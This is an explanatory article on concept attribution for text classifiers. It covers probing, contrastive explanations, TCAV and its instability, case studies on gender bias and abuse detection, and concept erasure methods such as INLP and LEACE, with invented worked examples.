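# Concept attribution for text classifiers: measuring which abstract concepts support or oppose a label

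## What does it mean for a concept to support or oppose a label?

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, for example "positive" or "negative" to a restaurant review, or an occupation to a biography. Concept attribution methods explain a classifier's output by measuring how far an abstract property of the text, such as negation, politeness or the gender of the person described, pushes the classifier towards one label and away from another. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether, say, a recruiting tool treats women's and men's biographies differently.

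*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a concept, somewhat loosely, as something that a person who knows the field can identify as present or absent in a text, given enough context. A concept therefore doesn't have to be tied to particular words, whereas much of the older work on explanation scores each token (a word or word fragment) of the input. In *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for concept-based explanations, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) observe that research on concepts still lags behind research on tokens, possibly because of a lack of good benchmarks.

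### From a text to a label

Occupation prediction is a standard test bed for this work. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. They inferred a binary gender for each person from the pronouns, a simplification they acknowledge. One of their made-up examples is a registered nurse called Nancy Lee. Without its first sentence, her biography mentions only a degree with honours from Lehigh University and some years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes.

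The classifier first passes this text through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a vector of numbers, the representation $h$. In the setup of Orgad and colleagues (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, the encoder is RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and $h$ is the vector it produces at a special token that stands for the whole input. A final linear layer then holds one weight vector $w_i$ for each label. Multiplying $h$ and $w_i$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the label's raw score, or logit:

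$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only labels are nurse, physician and accountant, and Nancy's biography gets logits of 3, 2 and 1 for them (these numbers are invented). The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "nurse". The margin of nurse over physician is 3 − 2 = 1. Since both logits come from the same $h$, that margin equals $(w_{nurse} - w_{physician}) \cdot h$, and the weights for accountant don't affect it.

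### Why a list of important words is not enough

A token-level explanation of this prediction might give high scores to "patient", "surgery" and "She", but that wouldn't really show whether gender mattered. "She" and "Nancy" both indicate gender, so masking either one leaves the other in place, and each can get a low score even if the classifier depends heavily on gender. The phrase "patient support" is legitimate evidence of nursing but may also be more common in women's biographies, and a single score cannot separate its link to nursing from its link to gender. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that heat maps over words assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption looks especially weak for a concept that runs through a whole text.

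De-Arteaga and colleagues found that these biographies reveal gender even without explicit indicators. They deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample balanced by gender within each occupation. Guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier that used only which words occurred scored 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network scored 68.2%. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother", but many others were weakly correlated with it, too many to delete. When they trained the occupation classifier on the scrubbed texts, it put more weight on the word "women" than it had when names and pronouns were available, a change that checking only the pronouns' scores would have missed.

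### Encoded is not the same as used

To look for a concept rather than individual words, a researcher can train a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the representation $h$. If the probe does well, $h$ encodes gender, but the occupation classifier may not use it.

As the algebra above shows, only differences between the labels' weight vectors affect which label the classifier chooses, and with $K$ labels those differences span at most $K - 1$ directions. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that chooses among 27 occupations, built on RoBERTa-large, whose representation has 1,024 dimensions. At most 26 directions out of 1,024 can therefore affect the choice of label, while a probe for gender can use all of them.

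A network can keep information that its task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained classifiers for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting representations, with 82.2% accuracy for the simplest encoder, against 82.4% when the training set was equally large but mixed in tense. Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. With random starting vectors, a comparable probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. These were small encoders of an older type, but current classifiers inherit far more from pretraining, so I expect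 them to keep more unneeded information, if anything.

To find out whether a classifier uses a concept, researchers deliberately change one factor, leave alone everything that doesn't depend on it, and compare the output before and after. This is called an intervention, and it can be made to the text. The word-occurrence classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male surgeons and only 54.5% of the female ones, which looks like an effect of gender but could come from other differences between the biographies. So they removed first names, swapped the gendered words for their opposites and kept the rest. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with that classifier, and for 12.2% and 4.6% with two others, which shows that the classifiers used those words. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this doesn't show what the classifiers would have predicted had the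 person been of the other gender, because much else in the biography might then have been different.

The change can also be made to the representation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, until no linear probe could find them. Probes had detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing part of speech, which probes also detected easily, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.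 Six properties is a small sample, and when removal from the last layer has no effect, an earlier layer may already have used the property. Still, the phrase result is a clear counterexample to the assumption that if a representation encodes a property, the model uses it.

Newer and larger models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They split the model's internal state into thousands of simpler features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own true-or-false answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements the difference between the first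 two groups was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features did have some effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a sharper separation in a single model. A conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there did nothing, and it began to affect the output only near layer 36.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a network that counts objects in images and found middle-layer vectors that influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. Each vector probably held a local piece of the evidence, whereas the probes tested for the total. A weak probe result may therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong thing.

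In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend following any such reading with an intervention. They add that even a successful intervention shows only that something matters, not what it does. For a classifier, one question this leaves open is which labels the concept helps to tell apart.

### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), that to explain an event is to give its cause, though only some of an event's many causes explain it. On Lipton's account, a good explanation cites a cause that made the difference between what happened and the alternative. In *Making a Difference*, he discusses a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened that year rather than in other years. If other countries also had a drought, it does not explain why the famine struck India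 rather than them, and the government's failure to store food may be the better explanation.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea and the psychological evidence for it to computer science. He adopted Lipton's terms, in which the fact is what happened and the foil is the alternative that did not. People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael, and each question needs its own answer. Some philosophers hold that not every why-question has an unstated foil, and that a person who is merely curious may want the whole causal story. But a classifier always chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its possible foils are known even if those philosophers are right.

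Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the point with the biography of a dentist, Dr Ismaili, who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. The title, the medical centre and the surgery could each explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant". They don't explain why it is "dentist" rather than "surgeon", because they fit a surgeon just as well. The main evidence for "dentist" in that comparison is the word "oral", while "surgery" counts against it.

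The same holds for concepts. Nancy's invented logits from earlier were 3 for nurse, 2 for physician and 1 for accountant. Removing gender from the representation might change them to 2, 2 and 0.

| Label | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Physician | 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Accountant | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

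Removing gender reduces the margin of "nurse" over "physician" from 1 to 0, so gender supported "nurse" against "physician". The margin over "accountant" stays at 2, so gender had no effect against that foil. The drop in the probability of "nurse" from 0.67 to 0.47 shows that gender mattered, but not which foil it mattered against. A concept opposes the fact against a foil if removing the concept widens the fact's margin over that foil. Jacovi and colleagues base their measure on this kind of comparison, using the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability.

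Miller distinguishes two kinds of alternative, foils and counterfactuals. A foil is another outcome, such as the label "physician". A counterfactual is a situation in which a supposed cause is absent or different, such as Nancy's biography with the gender changed. A complete statement about a concept's influence needs both.

### One text or all of them

The example so far concerns a single biography. Toker and colleagues call an explanation local if it describes a concept's influence on the output for one text, and global if it describes that influence over the whole distribution of texts. They call the effect of changing a concept the causal concept effect. It has one entry for each label, and the global effect is an average of the local ones.

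An average effect can hide how a concept affects individual texts. If removing gender lowers the margin of nurse over physician in women's biographies and raises it by the same amount in men's, the average effect over an even mix is zero, although the classifier uses gender on every text. Someone contesting a decision about her own application needs the local figure, while someone auditing a recruiting tool's general behavior needs the global one, preferably broken down by group.

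### Faithful and plausible

Any of these explanations can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

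People cannot check an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights accurately described how the model worked.

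Something like this can happen unintentionally. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examined classifiers that first select some words of a text and then predict the label from those words alone, a design that many had considered faithful by construction. For one such classifier of film reviews, a separate network that saw only the positions of the selected words guessed the predicted label 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The selection may therefore have encoded the label in a way that no reader would notice. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

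## How do concept activation vectors measure a concept's influence on a label?

A probe can find gender in a representation even when the occupation classifier doesn't use it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures whether a small step along the direction a linear probe has learned raises a label's logit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV for image classifiers, where the standard example is testing whether stripes support the label "zebra". TCAV also works for text classifiers because it only needs a differentiable output.

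### From examples to a score

An analyst who wants to know whether describing a woman supports the label "nurse" would proceed as follows.

1. Collect biographies of women and a set of random biographies.
2. Run both sets through the classifier up to a chosen layer and record each text's representation there.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its boundary is a flat surface. The vector of length one at right angles to that surface, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept direction $v_C$.
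4. Take the texts labelled "nurse" and compute, for each one, how fast the logit of "nurse" changes as the representation moves along $v_C$.
5. Report the share of these texts for which the logit rises.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative. For a text $x$ with representation $h$, and a label $k$ with logit $z_k$, it is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(h + \epsilon v_C) - z_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_k(h) \cdot v_C$$

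The TCAV score in step 5 is a share of the set $X_k$ of texts with label $k$:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

$S$ is a local measure, computed for a single input, and the TCAV score is a global measure, computed over a whole class. A score near 1 means the concept supports the label for almost all inputs in the class, and a score near 0 means it opposes the label.

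Any two sets of texts, even random ones, produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In their zebra example, "dotted" got a high score at one layer, and the test filtered it out. But the test only checks that the sign is consistent, so a concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount on every text still scores 1.

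TCAV's main advantage is that analysts can test any concept they can find examples of, without retraining the classifier. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron" in a widely used image network, although gender was not one of the network's labels. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough to serve as examples.

### Why the choice of layer matters

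Suppose the analyst picks the last layer, directly before the linear output. The logit there is $w_k \cdot h$, and its gradient is $w_k$ whatever the text, so

$$S_{C,k}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C$$

Every text gets the same derivative, so a single run of TCAV can only return 0 or 1. An average of 0.7 over many runs would then mean that 70% of the fitted directions pointed towards the label, not that the concept supports the label in 70% of the texts.

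A concept can also get the same TCAV score for two labels even though it favours one over the other. In an invented two-dimensional example, the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8), the weights for "nurse" are (2, 1) and the weights for "physician" are (1, 2). The derivatives are 2.0 for "nurse" and 2.2 for "physician", so gender gets a TCAV score of 1 for both labels. But each unit step along the gender direction lowers the margin of "nurse" over "physician" by 0.2. To find out which label the concept favours, the analyst would have to differentiate this margin instead of a single logit.

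At earlier layers, nonlinear steps lie between the representation and the output, so the gradient varies from text to text and the score can take values between 0 and 1. A concept's influence can also differ between layers. In Kim and colleagues' image networks, textures such as stripes already had an influence at early layers, while the influence of a race concept on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that directions from two layers are generally not interchangeable, because a fixed step at one layer becomes a different step for each input after passing through a nonlinear layer. They recommend computing directions at several layers. If only one layer is used, somebody may have picked it because it gave the expected answer.

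### How stable are the directions?

The random examples are a safeguard, but they also add noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that one run may give a score of 0.7, which would mean the concept supports the label, and the next 0.5, which would mean it has no consistent effect. They proved that if the concept examples stay fixed while the number $N$ of random examples grows, then under mild conditions the variance of the fitted direction shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples give about a tenth of the variance. Their experiments showed the same pattern, including those on IMDB film reviews with BERT and with SmolLM2, a small language model.

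By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew in most of their settings. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivative is close to zero. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, and a tiny change in the concept direction can flip the sign for these inputs, however precisely the direction is known. For BERT and a set of adjective concepts, the fitted variance levelled off at about 0.023 at one of the two layers tested, which is a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem would be worse directly before a linear output, because all texts share one derivative there and, if it is close to zero, a tiny change in the direction can flip the sign for all of them at once.

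Averaging many runs, as Kim and colleagues recommended, reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting a fixed budget of random examples into many runs of modest size. Someone who needs the direction itself, for example to remove it from the representation, should instead put as many examples as possible into each run and take the difference between the two sets' mean representations. Taking this difference is much faster than fitting a classifier and at least as stable for the same computing time.

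Averaging removes the noise from sampling a pool of random texts, but it can't correct for the choice of pool. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that directions can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary non-concept examples, and that an attacker can exploit this. In a skin-cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that using different non-concept examples substantially changed what a direction meant. Choosing the comparison deliberately partly addresses this problem. Kim and colleagues' "relative" directions separate one concept from a named alternative, such as women's biographies from men's, which at least makes clear what the direction contrasts.

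### Explicit and implicit abuse

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) made the most thorough use of TCAV on text classifiers. They asked whether abuse detectors trained before the COVID-19 pandemic could recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, from implicit abuse, which readers may not recognise unless they know about the pandemic. In one of their implicit examples, the writer insists that the disease is "wuhanvirus", not COVID-19.

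They trained RoBERTa-based classifiers on four datasets. Wiki (43,737 Wikipedia comments for training) and Founta (62,103 tweets) contain general abuse from before the pandemic. East-Asian Prejudice, or EA (16,000 tweets), and COVID-HATE, or CH (2,319 tweets), contain tweets from the pandemic. A fifth classifier, Wiki-exp, was trained only on explicit abuse. They annotated abusive tweets and found that 85% of those in CH were explicit, compared with 8% in the part of EA they checked. The classifiers trained on pre-pandemic data did much better on CH than on EA. The Wiki classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.69 on CH and 0.27 on EA, and the Founta classifier's was 0.65 and 0.29.

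To explain this gap, they defined six concepts with 100 tweets each and measured each classifier's sensitivity to them on 2,000 random tweets. The original method uses a linear separator, but this made the results depend so much on the choice of random texts that they could not reproduce the results. Instead, they computed 1,000 directions per concept, each the average representation of five randomly chosen concept tweets. The table gives the mean TCAV scores for the label "abusive".

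| Classifier | COVID-19, not hateful | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse (EA) | Implicit abuse (CH) | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| CH | 0.00 | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |
| Founta | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Wiki | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Wiki-exp | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The sixth concept, a set of unrelated tweets, served as the baseline and scored 0.00 throughout. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the older classifiers are sensitive to explicit but not implicit anti-Asian abuse, which matches these classifiers' performance on the two datasets. Only the classifier trained on EA is sensitive to both kinds of abuse.

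The pattern is convincing, but the individual numbers need careful interpretation. This recipe subtracts nothing, so an average of tweets contains whatever all tweets have in common as well as the concept. That is probably why unrelated tweets scored 0.00 and not 0.5, and it means that a zero in this table is not evidence that a concept opposes the label. The EA classifier's score of 0.70 has a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the 0.46 it would have if every run returned exactly 0 or 1, so it seems that about 70% of the directions pushed nearly all tweets towards "abusive". The intermediate values are also harder to dismiss than the conclusion suggests. Nejadgholi and colleagues count the Wiki classifier's 0.32 for implicit abuse as not significantly different from the baseline, but a t-test that treated the 1,000 runs as independent would find a large difference.

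A simpler test using the same material is to run the classifier on the 100 implicitly abusive tweets and count how many it flags. The derivative helps show how the concept influences the classifier on other texts, which is a slightly different question from whether a detector will catch a new kind of abuse.

### Choosing training texts by their explicitness

Nejadgholi and colleagues turned the method into a score for single texts, the degree of explicitness. They build each direction from two explicitly abusive tweets and the new text:

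$$v_{new} = \frac{1}{3}(r_1 + r_2 + r_{new})$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the representations of the two tweets, and $r_{new}$ is that of the new text. The degree of explicitness is the mean TCAV score over many such directions. The score stays close to 1 if the new text is explicitly abusive, and falls if the text shifts the direction away from the two tweets because it isn't. For both the Wiki and the Founta classifier, the distribution of this score was visibly different for explicit and implicit abuse, while the classifiers' confidence did not separate them.

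They proposed that a detector that already handles explicit abuse should learn from texts with a low score. They ranked the EA training tweets, added between 1,000 and 6,000 of the lowest-scoring ones to the Wiki training set, and retrained. For comparison, they added the tweets the classifier was least confident about.

| Tweets added to the Wiki training set | F1 on EA | F1 on CH | F1 on Wiki |
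|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with lowest explicitness | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 from EA | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Choosing tweets by explicitness worked better than using the full dataset and did not reduce performance on the original task. The gain came from higher recall, with slightly lower precision. The EA figures probably somewhat overstate the performance of both selection methods, since Nejadgholi and colleagues used the EA test set to find the best number of tweets.

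It is less clear that the score measures explicitness. The classifier labelled most low-scoring EA tweets as non-abusive, correctly or not, and most high-scoring ones as abusive, so the score may partly reflect the classifier's prediction. A third method, adding the tweets with the lowest predicted probability of abuse, would have shown how much the concept direction contributes beyond this prediction.

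### Is a concept enough for the label?

A concept can be good evidence for a label without guaranteeing that the label applies. Abusive posts often contain words of disgust or anger, but so do posts by people who describe being abused. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as globally sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the concept is present. A classifier has learned a false sufficiency if it labels posts as abusive whenever they express negative emotion, regardless of context.

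They compared three public RoBERTa classifiers, named after their training data: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. As a benchmark, they used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. Half of the sentences call a protected group something like "disgusting", and the other half tell somebody to stop doing so. They computed each classifier's accuracy at every decision threshold and subtracted the area under the accuracy curve from 1. A classifier that separates the two halves perfectly at every threshold scores 0, and one that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5. Jigsaw scored 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50.

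Then they tried to reach the same verdict without labelled test sentences. They filled the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with seven protected groups and nearly 400 words from an emotion lexicon, and this time they did fit linear separators, with 50 concept texts against 200 random tweets per run. Besides the usual TCAV score they computed a magnitude, which adds up the positive derivatives and divides by the number of texts:

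$$\text{TCAV}_{mag} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X,\ S(x) > 0} S(x)$$

The usual score was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so it did not distinguish them. The magnitude was 0.15 for TweetEval, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For Jigsaw it was 0.04, no higher than for random concepts. For Civil Comments, the magnitude of 0.05 was significantly above random, but the usual score of 0.67 was not.

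They repeated the comparison for four separate emotions, with 80 new test sentences for each, about groups such as doctors, teachers and Canadians.

| Classifier | Measure | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | False sufficiency | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Civil Comments | TCAV magnitude | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | False sufficiency | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
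| Jigsaw | TCAV magnitude | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | False sufficiency | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| TweetEval | TCAV magnitude | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

TweetEval is the worst of the three by both approaches, but the order of the other two is reversed, so the results only partly support Nejadgholi and colleagues' reading that the approaches agree. Of those two, Civil Comments has the higher false sufficiency and the lower magnitude for all four emotions. For anger, it does almost as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences (0.35 against 0.36), while its magnitude is about an eighth as large.

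Part of the trouble may be that magnitudes from different networks have no common unit. Doubling a network's representations and halving the weights applied to them would leave every prediction unchanged but halve the magnitude. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against using their metrics as absolute scores and recommend them for comparing classifiers, but this problem affects comparisons too. Dividing the derivative by the typical spread of the representations along the direction would help.

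### When a direction carries more than one concept

A linear separator uses any difference between its two sets of examples. In the sufficiency experiment, the concept texts were three-or-four-word statements about a group and the random texts were ordinary tweets. The resulting direction may represent negative emotion, but it may also represent short sentences, the plural, or the mention of Muslims or immigrants. Statements made from the same template with neutral adjectives would have been a better comparison set.

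Even with well-matched examples, related concepts tend to have similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues call a direction entangled with a second concept if inputs that show the second concept also score higher along it. The TCAV score for the first concept then includes the effect of the second without any indication. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes this to the usual practice of fitting each direction separately, which lets correlations in the data affect the directions. Among the 1,036 concept directions for language models in *From Stories to Features* (2026), the one for warmth against coldness in Qwen3-8B had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference (1 would mean the same direction).

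Correlated concepts can make an audit seriously misleading. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier for skin cancer on pictures without an artifact, the view through a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. The study then audited the classifier on datasets in which the artifact increasingly coincided with melanoma. Importance scores based on concept directions stayed high for the artifact on all of these datasets. For a second artifact that no training set contained, one of these scores varied between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, depending on the audit dataset. This experiment used images, but biographies and reviews also contain many correlated properties.

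To check for this problem, Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the directions of related concepts before interpreting any score. *From Stories to Features* describes a useful version of this check, which fits each concept's direction twice, on separate halves of the examples, and tests whether the two directions are more similar to each other than to the nearest other concept's direction. Rane and colleagues divide the variance of a layer's representations jointly among all the concepts and the label, rather than scoring concepts one at a time. Their method assigned both absent artifacts less than 1% of the variance at the last two layers, but a share of variance doesn't show whether a concept supports or opposes a label.

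### Concepts without a straight boundary

TCAV also assumes that a flat surface can separate the representations of texts with the concept from those of texts without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there's no reason to expect this. A classifier with a linear output has to make its labels linearly separable, but nothing in its training requires the same of concepts. In their example, the labels are tiger, lion, cow and zebra. If the four clusters of representations sit at the corners of a square, with tiger and zebra diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

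*Concept Activation Regions* represents a concept as a region of the representation space instead of a direction. A kernel support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, marks out the region where concept examples outnumber other examples. The TCAR score is the share of a label's examples that fall inside this region. On datasets of handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the paper reports correlations of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 between TCAR and the true share of each label's examples that show the concept, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

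This comparison favours TCAR almost by construction, because TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs together with a label, while TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept changes the label's logit. If a classifier encoded gender but didn't use it, TCAR would still be high for "nurse" as long as most nurses in the data were women. The curved boundary is better for finding a concept, but the score built on it again measures what the representation encodes. To recover sensitivity, an appendix proposes taking the logit's derivative along a local concept direction, the one in which the density of concept examples rises fastest at each point. The approach has had little testing on text. In a small experiment with an IMDB review classifier, a region for positive adjectives reached 87% accuracy on 60 held-out sentences, but the comparison sentences came from poems, so the region may have partly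 captured the difference between poetry and prose.

### Small steps and large ones

TCAV uses a derivative, which measures the effect of an infinitesimal step along the concept direction, but changing the gender of a biography is a large step. If the logit first rises and then falls as the representation moves along that direction, TCAV counts the concept as supporting the label even though the full change would lower the logit. This matters most for claims about sufficiency, which concern texts where the concept is fully present. The problem does not arise for logits when the representation feeds directly into a linear output layer, because the logits then change at a constant rate.

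*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shifts the representation along the concept direction instead of computing the derivative, then runs the rest of the network and records how the label's probability changes. This captures curvature that a derivative misses, but the analyst has to choose how far to shift. A shift that is too large can produce a representation that no real text would have, and the network's output there is little evidence of how it treats real texts. A sensible limit would be the distance between the average representations of texts with and without the concept.

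## What changes when a concept is erased from the classifier's representation?

TCAV measures the effect of a very small step along a concept direction. Erasure makes a larger change by removing everything that lies along that direction, or along several. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, a researcher erases the concept at a chosen layer, runs the rest of the model on what remains, and compares the new output with the original. A change suggests that the model used the concept, but the reliability of that inference depends mostly on how precisely the eraser works.

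### Removing one direction

A linear probe for a two-valued concept has a single weight vector $w$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the formula for removing that direction from a representation $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The result is at right angles to $w$, so the probe's weights now give every text the same score, zero.

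In the invented classifier from the TCAV section, the gender direction was (0.6, 0.8), the weights for "nurse" were (2, 1) and the weights for "physician" were (1, 2). A biography with representation (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the gender direction. Erasing gender subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the representation and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The logit of "nurse" falls from 5 to 1, and that of "physician" from 4 to −0.4. The margin of "nurse" over "physician" grows from 1 to 1.4, so gender favored "physician" over "nurse" in this text.

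Erasing the concept changed the margin by 0.4, which is the text's component along the concept direction (2) multiplied by the derivative (0.2 per unit step). When the output layer is linear, the only information that erasing a single direction adds to the derivative is how strongly each text shows the concept.

The formula sets the component along the concept direction to zero, which is not always a neutral value. If women's biographies average 3 along the gender direction and men's average 1, an erased biography sits at 0, below even the men's average, and every margin shifts for reasons that have little to do with gender. Setting the component to the overall average instead avoids this.

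### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing one probe's direction usually isn't enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal with new probes.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that its weights ignore.
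3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

Each round of INLP removes one direction for a two-valued concept and up to one per value for a concept with more values. INLP guarantees that the classifiers it trained no longer work. Researchers find empirically that no other linear classifier works either, but this result depends on when they stop. Elazar and colleagues stopped when accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common value. By then they had removed 36 of BERT's 768 dimensions for the start of a phrase, and 738 for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

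*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains why INLP needs so many rounds. INLP usually trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the two groups. Only the examples near the boundary determine its position. If most examples lie farther from it and are arranged differently, the groups can remain largely separable after the projection.

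### Mean projection and LEACE

Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose mean projection, which uses all the examples. It takes the difference between the two groups' average representations as $w$ and applies the formula above once. A concept with $n$ values needs $n - 1$ projections. On a set of word vectors, one mean projection removed gender as well as 10 to 15 INLP projections did, as judged by linear classifiers. INLP did better on some standard tests of bias, but adding random projections to mean projection produced the same gains, so INLP's advantage did not come from removing gender more thoroughly.

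*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that when every value of a concept has the same average representation, and only then, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the representation. This holds for any convex loss function, including the usual training losses. Mean projection meets this condition, and so do many other transformations. Among the linear maps with a constant shift that meet it, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance.

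LEACE first subtracts the overall average and "whitens" the data, which means rescaling it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then finds the part of each representation that lies in the directions correlated with the concept, reverses the whitening for that part, and subtracts it from the original:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ projects onto the directions correlated with the concept.

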